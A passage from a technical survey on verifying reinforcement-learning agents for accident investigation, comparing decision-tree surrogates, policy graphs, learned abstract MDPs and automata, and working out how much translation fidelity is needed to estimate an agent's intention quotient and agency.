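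The Hε bound could not have shown this. With an error rate of 0.021 and episodes of 200 steps, it allows the probabilities to differ by 4.2, but probabilities cannot differ by more than 1. The same calculation implies about four disagreements in an average full-length episode, so the close match on collisions depended on where the disagreements fell. Finding the match required simulation, which had already estimated the networks' collision probability without any tree.

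Other recent studies judge their surrogates mainly by reward. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) fitted a tree with 100 leaves to a network that reroutes electricity in a small simulated grid. They recorded only states in which at least one line was loaded above 85 percent. For each state, they sampled three actions from the network's probabilities, so the same state could appear with conflicting actions. The tree chose the network's most likely action in 78.3 percent of test states and one of the network's three most likely actions in 99.9 percent.

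Even 78.3 percent may overstate how well the tree matches the network. The tree's largest leaf covers 89.6 percent of the samples and assigns them all the same action, so average agreement can be high even if agreement on the remaining tenth is poor. An investigator should at least compare a surrogate's fidelity with that of a policy that always takes the most common action.

In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) fitted trees with up to 1,024 leaves to networks for ten standard control tasks, then removed branches step by step so that people could read the trees. Their best pruning method counts how often each part of the tree is used during test runs, deletes the least-used parts and keeps the deletion if the reward stays high enough. In one version of a spacecraft-landing task, a 32-leaf tree kept 87 percent of the 1,024-leaf tree's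 reward.

That procedure is risky for accident investigation because it deletes any branch whose removal barely changes the average reward. The agent may use such a branch only once in a thousand runs, but that may be when a pedestrian steps into the road.

Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2025), in *Explainable RL Policies by Distilling to Locally-Specialized Linear Policies*, replaced the tree with regions, each with its own linear formula for the action. Their algorithm adds a region wherever the existing formulas match the network too poorly, and merges neighbouring regions whose formulas are nearly the same. The algorithm optimises fidelity, but they evaluated the resulting policy by reward. The table shows the average rewards in these three studies.

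| Study | Task | Surrogate | Network's reward | Surrogate's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dmitruka and Freivalds | Power grid | Tree, 100 leaves | 4,530 | 5,584 |
| Ringer and Tokic | Landing a spacecraft | Tree, up to 1,024 leaves | 149 | 233 |
| Ringer and Tokic | Swimming robot | Tree, up to 1,024 leaves | 355 | 355 |
| Ringer and Tokic | Running robot | Tree, up to 1,024 leaves | 8,898 | 5,023 |
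| Ringer and Tokic | Two-legged walker | Tree, up to 1,024 leaves | 3,917 | 1,815 |
| Deproost and colleagues | Reaching a goal past a pit | 13 linear formulas | 16.60 | 12.66 |
| Deproost and colleagues | Driving up a hill | 32 linear formulas | 93.48 | 93.53 |

None of this work shows that a surrogate needs few samples. The 100,000 pairs for the drones and the 125,000 for the cars at junctions are about as many as the 120,000 states in the crosswalk model. Deproost and colleagues ran the network for up to 250,000 steps (5,000 episodes of up to 50 steps) to learn the task with the pit. A state in that task has only two coordinates, so an analyst could have covered a 100 × 100 grid with 10,000 queries. The researchers had fast networks and no reason to limit the number of samples, so a more careful design might need far fewer.

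### Good controllers and poor witnesses

In the power grid study, the surrogate tree kept the grid running for the full three weeks in 59 of 100 test episodes, compared with 37 for the network. Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest several reasons. The network was only partly trained and sometimes drew a bad action at random, whereas the tree always acts the same way in the same state. The tree also learned only from stressed situations, where decisions matter most.

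Suppose an investigator wants to know how likely the network was to let the grid fail within three weeks. The estimate from the test episodes is 63 percent, but replacing the network with the tree would give 41 percent. This 22-point difference is a translation error, even though grid operators would prefer the lower failure rate.

A surrogate can outperform its teacher because fitting removes whatever looks like noise. For example, a network driving a car might brake in 95 percent of the states in which a pedestrian is close and accelerate in the other 5 percent. A small tree that puts all these states in one leaf will brake in every one of them. Its fidelity there is 95 percent, and it drives more safely than the network, but it doesn't show that the network sometimes accelerates towards a pedestrian.

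In *Boolean Decision Rules for Reinforcement Learning Policy Summarisation*, McCarthy, Nair and colleagues (2022) extracted readable if-then rules from 1,500 episodes of an agent crossing a small grid with lava. The rules predicted whether the agent would turn or go forward with 80 percent accuracy, and whether it would turn left or right with 84 percent. One rule was that the agent turns if there is lava ahead, and the agent followed it 99 percent of the time. An investigator would ask about the remaining 1 percent, when the agent did not turn.

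A surrogate can also introduce failures that the original network does not have. Bastani and colleagues fitted a tree with 31 nodes to a network that plays a simplified *Pong*, and both achieved a perfect score in tests. A solver then searched all permitted starting positions and found one near the edge of the screen from which the tree could miss the ball. The original network did not fail from that position. The researchers repaired the tree by adding a rule and could then prove that it never loses. The proof applies only to the repaired tree, so the network might still lose from some other position.

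In the task with the pit, more than 13 percent of the surrogates' runs were outliers, with an average reward of about −8. An agent loses 10 points for falling into the pit. Only 2.4 percent of the network's runs were outliers, and their average reward was about +8. Deproost and colleagues observed that the surrogates often failed to steer around the pit. Someone who judged the network by these surrogates might wrongly conclude that it often fell into the pit, which it nearly always avoided.

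Equal reward also doesn't prove that two policies behave alike. Al-Tamari and Kadour's tree balanced the pole for the full 1,000 steps in all 50 test episodes, just as the network did. But the network made small, smooth corrections, while the tree kept switching the force from one side to the other. The two policies would score the same on whether the pole falls but very differently on whether the cart jerks.

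Readable rules can also mislead because a tree can reach actions similar to the network's using different information. The power grid network relied mostly on how heavily the lines were loaded, while the tree relied mostly on which parts of the grid were connected, so an investigator can't infer the network's reasons from the tree's questions.

Fidelity is therefore a better target than reward for an investigator, but average fidelity over all states is not enough. Calculating how far errors in particular states shift the intention quotient is a separate task.

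### Knowing how the controller was trained

In the counting argument, the number of samples needed depends on how many policies are possible, and knowing how the agent was trained can rule some out. *Model Extraction Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning Based Controllers* (Sajid, Shen and Shoukry, 2023) considers an attacker who wants to copy a network controller and knows its design, its training reward and the approximate physics of the system.

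Their method has two phases. Before observing the controller, the attacker searches for settings of the network's weights at which small changes no longer improve the reward, since training tends to stop at such points. The attacker then watches the real controller and discards every setting that produces an output differing from the observed action by more than a fixed tolerance.

For a controller that swings up a pendulum, the search produced 2,047 candidate policies. After 150 observations, an average of 4.24 remained across 25 trials. For a car that must climb out of a valley, 150 observations reduced 9,136 candidates to an average of 6.13. By the counting formula, identifying one of 2,047 policies to within 1 percent takes about 1,060 randomly drawn queries, compared with 22,900 for the trees with 30 questions.

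The search covers a grid of possible weights that grows exponentially with the number of weights, so the method is not practical for networks of ordinary size. The pendulum's network had only 11 adjustable numbers. A single observed trace could also fail to rule out a wrong candidate. In one trial with the car, a candidate stayed within the tolerance along the whole observed trace but exceeded it elsewhere in the state space.

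The method also assumes that the reward is known, which is a problem when investigating intent because the reward may be in dispute. If a manufacturer trained a car on something other than the reward it discloses, the real controller may not be among the candidates. If the observations eliminate every candidate, the investigator learns that the disclosed information is wrong. But if a candidate happens to fit the observations, the investigator gets a policy that optimizes the disclosed reward and is likely to show no sign of wrongful intent.

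### Correcting the surrogate with queries

An analyst can use a surrogate without trusting it. The following combination is an inference from the methods above, not a published algorithm. It requires the MDP and a deterministic, memoryless agent.

The analyst fits a tree to the network's answers so far, then forms a mixed policy that takes the network's action in every queried state and the tree's action in all others. They build the Markov chain that this policy induces, starting from the states on the traces. The mixed policy and the network behave identically until a run enters an unqueried state, so their probabilities of the event differ by at most the probability of entering such a state before the outcome is decided.

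Storm can compute that chance from the chain. If it is 0.03, the estimate is off by at most 0.03, even if the tree is wrong in every state the analyst has not queried. If the chance is too high, the analyst queries the states that contribute most to it, refits the tree and repeats the calculation. Once the analyst has queried every state in the chain, the chain is the same one COOL-MC would have built.

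The tree provides a best guess within the bound but does not affect the bound itself. It also predicts which states the agent is likely to enter next, so the analyst can query several of them at once. If the agent is slow, the analyst could stop as soon as the remaining error is too small to change the verdict.

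## Building a smaller model of the agent from its traces

An accident investigator may be unable to query the network, for instance because a software update has since replaced it. Often nobody has written an MDP of the street either, and the only evidence is recorded behaviour. The investigator can then sort the recorded states into groups, count what the agent did in each group and what happened next, and analyse the resulting small model in place of the agent.

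This approach does not require access to the network, its reward or its input format. Agents that choose at random need no special treatment, because the analyst counts how often they take each action. An investigator can also trace every number in the model back to particular recordings, which could help in court.

Grouping also lets the analyst combine pieces of different traces. Suppose the logs contain 1,000 approaches to a crossing with a parked truck, and a pedestrian steps out late in 20 of them. Across all crossings, the logs contain 500 late step-outs, of which 25 end in a collision. The estimated probability of a collision on an approach with a parked truck is then 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001. Counting collisions in those 1,000 approaches alone would give a poor estimate, since only about one collision would be expected. But the combined estimate is right only if a late step-out is equally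 likely to end in a collision with and without a truck.

### Policy graphs

Hayes and Shah developed the best-known version, the policy graph, in 2017 to explain the behaviour of robots. An analyst builds one as follows.

1. Record traces that include the agent's actions.
2. Choose a list of predicates, which are statements that are either true or false in a state, such as "a pedestrian is within 10 metres".
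3. Put all states with the same true predicates into one group, which becomes a node of the graph.
4. For each group g, count the visits N(g), the visits in which the agent took action a, N(g, a), and how many of those led to group g′, N(g, a, g′).
5. Estimate the agent's policy and the environment's response from these counts:

P(a | g) = N(g, a) / N(g)

P(g′ | g, a) = N(g, a, g′) / N(g, a)

If a car entered a group 200 times, braked on 190 of those occasions and moved to a slower group after 171 of the 190, the estimated probabilities are 0.95 for braking and 0.9 for slowing down after braking. Together, the two sets of probabilities define a Markov chain over the groups, so a model checker can compute the probability of any event that the predicates can express.

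The calculation assumes that the future depends only on the current group, which may be false even if the future depends only on the current state in the original process. Suppose one group contains both states where a pedestrian is about to step into the road and states where the pedestrian is about to walk away. States of the first kind always come after group A and lead to a collision, while states of the second kind always come after group B and do not. If both kinds are equally common, the graph gives a collision probability of 0.5 from both A and B, although the true values are 1 and 0.

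More predicates can separate such cases, but they spread the recordings over more groups. As with queries to a random agent, estimating one action's probability to within 0.05 takes 738 visits to the group. If the agent spends a thousandth of its time in that group, the analyst needs about 738,000 recorded steps.

### Policy graphs in a simulated kitchen

*Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) tested the method on *Overcooked-AI*, a simulated game in which two agents cook and deliver onion soup. The agents put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps, fill a dish and carry it to a counter. The researchers built each graph from 1,500 episodes of up to 400 steps each, for a total of at most 600,000 steps.

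Their basic predicates covered what the agent was holding, the state of each pot and the next move towards each useful object. Richer versions added what the partner was holding, where the partner stood, or both. With one pot, the full set in *Policy Graphs and Intention* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2025) allows about 4 million combinations. Far fewer can occur, because the agent's position determines most of the next moves towards objects, but neither paper reports how many nodes its graphs had.

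To test the graphs, the researchers replaced the agent with a policy that draws actions from the graph's probabilities. The table shows how much the pair's average reward changed in two kitchens. The agents share a cramped room in "Simple", while in "Random 0" a counter separates them and they must pass ingredients across it.

| Agent and kitchen | Original reward | Basic predicates | With partner's item | With partner's position | With both |
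|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with another network, Simple | 388 | −19 | −16 | −8 | −4 |
| Trained with an imitation of a human, Simple | 251 | −61 | −35 | −25 | −7 |
| Trained with another network, Random 0 | 395 | −20 | −16 | −12 | −20 |
| Trained with an imitation of a human, Random 0 | 108 | −108 | −108 | +1 | +9 |

(The paper's formula for the change has the opposite sign, but a drop of exactly the original reward only makes sense as a fall to zero.)

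In the last row, a graph without the partner's position produced an agent that received no reward, and adding the position restored the full reward. An investigator with only logs could not run this test, because it requires the environment. They could hold back some traces and check how well the graph predicts them, but a graph that predicts well on average may still be wrong in the few states that matter.

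Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues illustrate this with a traffic light that is green only 5 percent of the time. Their agent goes up when the light is green, goes left when it is yellow and picks any direction except up when it is red. One graph merges yellow with red and the other merges yellow with green. Only the first can represent the rule "go up on green, never on red", but the second leaves less uncertainty about the agent's actions on average because green is rare. An analyst who chose predicates by average uncertainty would choose the wrong graph. The same could happen with a car, because the moments before an accident are also rare.

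### Desires and the intention value

An analyst can use a policy graph to see what the agent does next, but not what it is working towards. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues therefore let a person propose desires, each made up of a set of groups of states and an action to take in one of those groups. For example, the desire to serve soup means taking the action "interact" while holding soup and facing the delivery counter.

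The intention value I(g) is the probability that the agent will fulfil the desire, starting from group g. Outside the desire's groups, it is an average over what the agent does and what follows:

I(g) = Σ P(a | g) · Σ P(g′ | g, a) · I(g′)

The first sum runs over the actions and the second over the next groups. In the desire's groups, the desired action contributes its full probability because it fulfils the desire at once. The algorithm starts from these groups and works backwards, ignoring contributions below a small limit, usually 0.0001. Apart from this cut-off, the result is the agent's probability of the event, pπ, computed in the graph instead of the MDP.

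The analyst then picks a commitment threshold C and attributes the intention to the agent wherever I(g) is at least C. Two scores describe the result. Interpretability is the share of time the agent spends in groups with an attributed intention:

interpretability = Σ P(g), over all groups with I(g) ≥ C

Reliability is the average intention value in those groups, weighted by how often the agent visits them:

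reliability = Σ P(g) · I(g) / Σ P(g), over the same groups

A higher threshold makes the attributions more reliable but leaves more behaviour unexplained. With a threshold of 0.5 and desires for cooking and serving, the method attributed an intention to the agent trained with another network in the Random 0 kitchen 77 percent of the time, with a reliability of 91 percent. Reliability was also very high in the Simple kitchen, but the method attributed an intention to the agents that specialised in serving soup only about 15 percent of the time.

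The reliability score is less impressive than it looks because it averages values that are all at least the threshold C. When C is 0.5, the score cannot fall below 50 percent. It also comes from the graph's own probabilities rather than from a count of how often new runs fulfilled the attributed intentions. A graph with badly chosen groups could therefore have a high score and still be wrong.

In one state, the agent trained with an imitation of a human stood at a finished pot with a dish in its hand, but its intention value for serving soup was only 0.505. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues found that the value was low because the agent often let its partner serve the soup when the partner might also be fetching a dish. The agent did this because a partner left holding a dish stopped cooking.

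In another run, the agent got stuck while holding soup in front of a counter with an onion on it. It kept alternating between interacting with the counter and turning away. None of the 1,500 recorded episodes contained this situation, so it was missing from the graph and had no intention value. An accident may well involve a situation that is missing from the recordings, particularly if it happened because the agent had never seen anything like it.

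### High values without any influence

The intention value does not account for what other policies would have achieved. Suppose a pedestrian falls onto an icy road two metres ahead of a car, and the car will hit them with probability 0.95 whatever the driver does. The intention value for the collision is 0.95 whether the driver brakes or accelerates, so with any threshold up to 0.95, both drivers count as intending the collision. In the method of Cano Córdoba and colleagues, agency is zero here and the intention quotient is undefined.

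Montese's planned comparison with the highest attainable value would not solve this, because the braking driver reaches that value too.

In the kitchen experiments, an agent that moved entirely at random was still assigned intentions with high reliability in states where random actions eventually fulfil a desire. It spent less than 0.1 percent of its time in such states, so its interpretability score was very low and nobody would mistake it for a purposeful agent. Someone investigating a single accident can't rely on that score, because the accident may have happened in one of those states.

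The opposite error can also occur. If a driver does everything possible to hit someone but can succeed only with probability 0.3, a threshold of 0.5 attributes no intention, even though the driver's intention quotient could be 1.

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues designed the value to explain behaviour, not to assign blame, and soup is rarely delivered unless an agent acts. Their separate test for why an agent took an action calculates how much that action is expected to raise the intention value. In the example with the icy road, no action raises it. But the test compares the action only with the average of the agent's own choices. If an agent always takes the same action in a group, the average covers only that action, so the expected rise is always zero outside the desire's groups. The test then has to rely on whether the action could raise the value by luck.

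### Adding the missing comparison

A policy graph estimates what follows each action the agent has taken, so an analyst can use it to compute the highest and lowest probabilities, but only over those actions. If the agent takes just one action in each group, the graph contains no alternatives. The highest and lowest probabilities then both equal the agent's own, and agency is zero everywhere.

When an agent does take several actions in a group, the comparison can be misleading because the agent had reasons for choosing differently. Suppose a careful driver enters the group "pedestrian within 10 metres" 100 times. In 50 cases the pedestrian is 3 metres away, and the driver brakes but still hits them 10 times. In the other 50 the pedestrian is 9 metres away, and the driver coasts and hits them once. The graph gives collision probabilities of 0.20 for braking and 0.02 for coasting, so always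 coasting looks like the safest policy. The driver's overall collision probability is 11/100 = 0.11, so the quotient is (0.11 − 0.02) / (0.20 − 0.02) = 0.5, a middling score, even though the driver took the safest action every time.

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues acknowledge that such "what if" questions cannot be answered with their graphs from observation alone. They suggest that an analyst with access to the environment could try the actions missing from the graph. An investigator without access could add traces from other drivers to supply some of these actions, since the same action in the same state has the same consequences whoever takes it. The groups would still have to be fine enough to separate 3 metres from 9.

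An investigator who has an MDP but cannot query the agent could combine the methods above in another way, though this is an inference and not a published algorithm. The investigator assigns each state of the MDP to its group and uses the recorded action frequencies as the agent's policy there. In groups the agent never visited, the choice of action is left open. The model checker computes the lowest and highest probability of the event over those open choices, as in importance-driven testing. The MDP allows comparison with other policies, so the logs only have to show what the agent does. These bounds hold only if the frequencies are accurate and the agent behaves the same way throughout each group.

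### Automatic grouping

Choosing predicates by hand takes expertise, and a bad choice can ruin the graph. Topin and Veloso (2019) automated this step in their abstracted policy graphs, grouping recorded states using the agent's actions and a learned estimate of the reward it can expect from each state. Bewley and Lawry (2021) used a decision tree that splits the states into regions with similar actions, expected rewards and changes in state from one step to the next.

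Such groups can be hard to explain to a court. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues give the example of a predicate "sugar_high" whose threshold was set by an algorithm and has no meaning to a person. Grouping by action also worsens the problem of missing alternatives, because a perfect split leaves only one action in each group. But such a split is ideal for an investigator who takes the comparison from a separate MDP.

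### Learned models with guarantees

Neither kind of graph comes with a bound on the error in its probabilities. *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2021) presents a method that provides one. It uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input into a short code and reconstruct the input from that code. The method has five steps.

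1. Run the trained agent in its environment and record the transitions.
2. Train an encoder φ that turns each state into a string of 9 to 16 bits, which allows between 512 and 65,536 codes. Some bits are reserved for labels such as "unsafe", so no code can contain both safe and unsafe states.
3. At the same time, train a model P̄ that predicts the next code from the current code and action, and a distilled policy that chooses its action from the code alone.
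4. Run the distilled policy in the real environment and measure how well P̄ predicts what happens.
5. Compute the probability of the event in the small model.

The result is a small MDP with an explicit policy, even if the original environment is continuous and nobody knows its transition probabilities.

The bound depends on the transition loss L. For each state and action, L compares the true probabilities of the next codes with those in the model, then averages the difference over the states and actions of the distilled policy. Let V(s, a) be the discounted probability of the event in the real environment, where an event t steps away counts only γᵗ for some discount factor γ below 1. Let V̄ be the same quantity in the small model. Then

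average of |V(s, a) − V̄(φ(s), a)| ≤ γL / (1 − γ)

The analyst cannot compute L exactly but can estimate an upper limit on it from a run of T steps. At each step, they take the probability that the model gave to the code that actually followed and subtract it from 1. The average of these numbers is the estimate L̂. To be within ε of the true average with a confidence of 1 − δ, the analyst needs

T ≥ ln(4/δ) / (2ε²)

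With the values from the experiments, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.005, T is about 33,400 steps, however large the environment is. These steps only check a finished model, and training it takes more.

The division by 1 − γ makes the guarantee much weaker. With γ = 0.99, the bound multiplies every error by 99. Keeping the sampling error alone below 0.05 at 95 percent confidence then requires an ε of about 0.0005, which takes about 8.6 million steps.

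The estimate also counts randomness in the environment as error. If a car's speed after coasting has two equally likely values, even a perfect model gives the actual outcome a probability of only 0.5, so this step adds 0.5 to the sum. Delgrange and colleagues note this effect, and in most of their experiments the estimated loss was between 0.2 and 0.6.

### What the guarantee covers

The theory relies on mild assumptions. The environment must keep returning to the same states, which is true of any task that restarts after each episode. Rewards must also be bounded, and the encoder must preserve labels exactly.

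The guarantee applies only to the distilled policy. Delgrange and colleagues found that the distilled and original policies earned similar rewards, but an investigator needs more than that. To check the model, the analyst must also run the distilled policy in the environment, so logs of the original agent are not enough.

The bound is an average over the states the distilled policy visits, so it is weak for states the policy rarely visits. If two states s₁ and s₂ have the same code, their event probabilities differ by at most γL / (1 − γ) × (1/ξ(s₁) + 1/ξ(s₂)), where ξ(s) is the fraction of steps the policy spends in state s. If the policy visits each of the two states once in 10,000 steps, the sum of the reciprocals is 20,000.

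A follow-up paper, *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2023), replaced the training objective with one that directly reduces the loss in the bound. The new method distilled policies up to ten times faster and removed a common failure of the first method, in which the encoder mapped nearly all states to the same code. The table shows the selected models for five standard control tasks. The last column applies the bound for events to the measured loss, with γ = 0.99.

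| Task | Codes | Training steps | Transition loss | Failure probability in the model | Error allowed by the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 512 | 120,000 | 0.40 | 0.032 | 40 |
| Driving up a hill | 1,024 | 232,000 | 0.38 | 0 | 38 |
| Swinging up a two-part arm | 8,192 | 430,000 | 0.65 | 0.002 | 64 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 16,384 | 320,000 | 0.13 | 0.070 | 13 |
| Swinging up a pendulum | 8,192 | 370,000 | 0.54 | 0.035 | 53 |

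All of these errors are far above 1, so the bound excludes nothing in any of the tasks. To guarantee an average error of at most 0.1, the measured loss would have to be about 0.001. The models may still be much better than the bound guarantees. The expected discounted reward in the model differed from the reward measured in the real environment by 0.04 to 4.3, on a scale from −50 to 50. This tested only reward, and an investigator would need the same kind of test for the accident.

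Each training step uses a whole batch of transitions, so the figures in the table are not counts of recorded steps, but they show that the method was not designed for scarce data. Delgrange and colleagues also found that distilling policies that react strongly to small disturbances, such as those for simulated robots, took a lot of work.

Later work from this line of research builds the small model while the agent is still learning. *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees* (2024) presents a training procedure that produces both a small model and a concise policy. A manufacturer could use it to build cars whose networks need no translation later, but it does not help with a network that is already driving a car.

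### Why the learned model cannot supply the extremes

An analyst who also uses a learned MDP to compute the highest and lowest probabilities of the event takes a risk. As Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025) explain in *Deep SPI*, a model learned from one policy's behaviour can be badly wrong about states that policy rarely visits, with little effect on the measured loss. In their example, the model assigns a reward of 20 to a region where all real rewards are negative, so the best policy in the model heads straight for that region. Similarly, an analyst computing the worst possible driver could get one that exploits an error in the model.

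Grouping states can hide what would happen if the agent acted differently. In a small maze, two cells are equally good if the agent moves right, but moving up earns a bonus in one and a large penalty in the other. A standard training method gave both cells the same code, and its agent never learned to move up. Similarly, if a car always brakes, a state with a pedestrian ahead and one with an empty road might get the same code if both are safe, even though accelerating would have very different results.

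Delgrange and colleagues prove a bound for other policies, but only those close to the one that produced the data. In each state, the new policy must use the same set of actions as the original, and no action's probability may grow by a factor of 1/γ or more. With γ = 0.99, an action that the agent takes half the time could rise to at most about 50.5 percent. If the original agent is deterministic, no other policy qualifies. The best and worst policies for causing a collision usually take only one action in each state, so the bound does not cover them. An investigator therefore still needs an MDP from another source to compute agency.

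### Automata for agents with memory

All the models so far assume that the agent reacts only to the current state or group. If the agent remembers earlier observations, the analyst can try to represent it as a finite-state controller, also called a finite-state machine. A machine with two memory states could describe a car that drives slowly for the rest of the street after detecting a child.

An analyst with full access to a recurrent network can extract such a machine by dividing the network's memory into discrete states, as Carr and colleagues did. Koul, Greydanus and Fern (2018) used this approach on Atari games and obtained a perfect *Pong* player with three memory states and ten distinct observations. A complicated network may therefore use very little memory, although *Pong* is a simple game.

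An analyst who can run the network but not see its memory can learn a finite-state machine from its outputs. The classic algorithm for this is L*, which Dana Angluin published in 1987 and which can be adapted to agents.

1. Reset the agent, feed it a sequence of observations and record its actions.
2. Treat two sequences as leading to the same memory state if the agent reacts identically to every continuation tried so far.
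3. Build a machine from these memory states.
4. Look for a sequence on which the machine and the agent disagree. If there is one, add it to the data and return to step 2.

An improved version by Rivest and Schapire needs on the order of kn² + n log m test sequences, where k is the number of possible observations, n the number of memory states and m the length of the longest disagreement found. With ten possible observations and ten memory states, the first term is 1,000. But a driving agent can receive an enormous number of observations, so the analyst would first have to group them, which carries the same risks as in a policy graph.

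An analyst who cannot inspect the network has no perfect way to do step 4. The usual substitute is random testing, which can miss a rare sequence that triggers dangerous behaviour.

An analyst who has only logs cannot choose the sequences. Learning algorithms for this case start with a tree of all recorded histories and merge histories after which the agent behaved similarly. This works only if the same histories appear many times in the logs, and with ten possible observations per step there are 100,000 possible histories of length five. Delgrange and colleagues mention one system, DeepSynth, that learns an automaton from traces, but it uses the automaton to guide an agent's training towards rare rewards, not to reconstruct the policy of an agent that is already trained.

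A finite-state machine describes only the agent, so the analyst still has to combine it with an MDP to compute the probability of an accident. Combining the car model, which has 120,000 states, with a machine as small as the one for *Pong* would give at most 360,000 states, which is still small enough for Storm.

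## How accurate the translation must be, and in which states

Cano Córdoba and colleagues require a translation to be "accurate enough" for an accountability process. The numerical accuracy this requires depends on how much a wrong action can change the intention quotient. Nobody seems to have worked this out, so the calculations below are inferences from the definitions, except those with a cited source.

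### From a wrong action to a wrong quotient

The agent and its translation behave identically until they reach a state where the translation has the wrong action. Let D(s) be the chance that a run from s reaches such a state before the outcome is settled.

With ε as the average share of wrong actions in the states the agent visits and H as the number of steps, the limit on a surrogate's error applies to any translation:

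|pπ(s) − p̂(s)| ≤ D(s) ≤ εH

where p̂ is the probability under the translation. Farooq and Iqbal state the same limit for their drones' decision trees.

The highest and lowest probabilities come from the MDP and contain no translation error. The error in the quotient is therefore the error in the agent's probability divided by agency:

error in ρ(s) ≤ D(s) / σ(s) ≤ εH / σ(s)

For a trace, the analyst divides the average error over its states by their average agency.

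In the car study, agency was 0.18 on the original trace, so a probability error of 0.05 can move the quotient by 0.28. After the counterfactual traces, agency was 0.5, and the same error can move the quotient by 0.10. An average probability error of 0.0036 (0.02 × 0.18) would have been enough to raise the original trace's quotient from 0.73 to the threshold of 0.75.

A fidelity of 99 percent guarantees only that the probability error over 30 steps is at most 0.30. At an agency of 0.5, the quotient could then be off by as much as 0.60, which is more than the distance between the two verdicts' thresholds. To guarantee that the quotient is within 0.05 of its true value over 30 steps, the fidelity would have to be about 99.92 percent at an agency of 0.5, and 99.97 percent at 0.18.

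These limits are worst cases. For the drones, the limit ruled out nothing, yet their trees came close to the networks on safety. Besides collisions, the probabilities of leaving the grid and of keeping a safe distance differed by at most 0.6 percentage points. The trees matched the networks less well on teamwork, with a difference of 3.7 percentage points for coordinated captures. About 68 percent of the disagreements between the trees and the networks occurred where a drone had at least three others within communication range, and disagreements there affect teamwork more than safety.

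But fidelity and run length alone cannot give a better limit. Foster and colleagues cite a proof that the corresponding limit on lost reward is tight, up to a constant factor, even in MDPs with three states. An analyst who wants a stronger guarantee also has to know in which states the errors occur.

### One wrong action in 102 states

In the invented example with two decisions, the agent acts in 102 states: 100 lead-up states plus s0 and s1. An agent that chooses a in s0 and "hit" in s1 has a quotient of 1. A translation that is correct everywhere except in s1, where it has "avoid", has a fidelity of 101/102, or 99 percent, but it lowers the probability of the event from 0.72 to 0.08 and the quotient from 1 to 0.10. A translation that is correct in s0 and s1 but wrong in all 100 lead-up states has a fidelity of 2 percent, yet its quotient is exactly right because the agent's actions in the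 lead-up states don't affect it.

Gross observed something similar in the November 2026 study of policy networks written by language models. One task required a taxi to complete two jobs without carrying a passenger with less than 4 units of fuel. The model checker computed every optimal action in each state where the outcome was not yet decided. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote a network that chose an optimal action in 37.9 percent of those states but met the requirement with probability 1.

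The language model then edited the weights using a list of the states in which its network had chosen badly. Agreement with the optimal actions rose to 98.4 percent, but the probability of meeting the requirement fell to 0. Another edit, based on feedback from the model checker, restored that probability to 1.

The full model had 6,880 states, so the repaired network chose badly in at most about 110 of them. Gross reports only probabilities of 0 or 1 for the taxi, which suggests that its moves involve no chance. If so, the taxi follows a single path from the start, and one wrong action on that path can make it fail.

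The two networks' results also determine the quotient. One reached a probability of 1 and the other 0, which are the highest and lowest possible values, so agency at the start is 1. The quotient for meeting the requirement fell from 1 to 0 while agreement rose by 60 percentage points. This was the only one of 24 runs in which a repair did this much damage. In the same study, two other networks chose an optimal action in 39 percent of states but still completed both jobs with probability 1.

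Gross compared the network with a list of optimal actions rather than another agent, so the 98.4 percent is not strictly a measure of fidelity. But an investigator who accepted a translation because it matched 98.4 percent of an agent's choices would be relying on the same kind of average.

### Whose states to test

Fidelity also depends on the states in which the analyst measures it. Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?*, distinguishes fidelity in the states that the original agent visits, in those that the surrogate visits, and in states selected for a particular question. The three can differ widely because the two policies visit different states after they choose different actions. In Bewley's simulated traffic example, the largest decision trees matched more than 99.9 percent of the actions in unseen test data, but medium-sized trees were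 about twice as good at avoiding crashes.

The survey *Physical AI* (2026) likewise recommends testing robots on whole tasks, not only on recorded data.

For the intention quotient, the relevant states are those the agent can reach from the original and counterfactual traces. Averaging the translation's accuracy over all 120,000 states of the car model would include many that the car never enters, and averaging it over the car's ordinary driving would include mostly empty road.

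D avoids part of this problem because it is defined over whole runs. Foster and colleagues prove that the chance of the two policies ever choosing differently during a run is the same whichever policy chooses the actions. An analyst can therefore simulate the translation, which takes almost no time, and then query the agent in the states the translation visited. This suits a slow agent because no query depends on the answer to another, so several copies of the agent can answer them in parallel.

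### Testing whole runs

An investigator can test D without estimating fidelity first. For each run, they pick a state from the traces at random, simulate the translation from there until the outcome is settled, and check every action against the agent's. If D averaged 0.025 or more over the traces, the chance of 119 runs without a disagreement would be at most 0.975¹¹⁹, or just under 5 percent. So if 119 runs produce no disagreement, the investigator can be 95 percent confident that the average probability error is below 0.025, which keeps the quotient within 0.05 when agency is 0.5.

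Estimating the agent's probability by simulation takes far more runs. The table lists how many the statistical model checking formula requires for the same target, a quotient within 0.05 at 95 percent confidence.

| Agency | Allowed probability error | Runs to estimate the probability directly | Clean runs to confirm a translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.025 | 2,950 | 119 |
| 0.18 | 0.009 | 22,800 | 332 |

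The numbers apply to a single state, or to all the states of a trace together if the investigator divides the runs evenly among them. At 30 steps per run, 119 runs take at most 3,570 queries.

The saving requires an almost perfect translation. A translation that goes wrong in 1 percent of runs is good enough at an agency of 0.5, but it has only a 30 percent chance of completing 119 runs without a disagreement. Building the translation also takes queries, which the table does not count. If the test finds a wrong action, the investigator can correct it but must then test the new translation on fresh runs.

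### Weighting errors by agency

The investigator can tighten the bound by taking into account the state where the first disagreement occurs. If both policies belong to the allowed set, the agent's probability of the event and the translation's both lie between the lowest and highest possible values in that state, so they differ by at most the state's agency. For example, a wrong action in a state with an agency of 0.02 can change the probability from that state on by at most 0.02.

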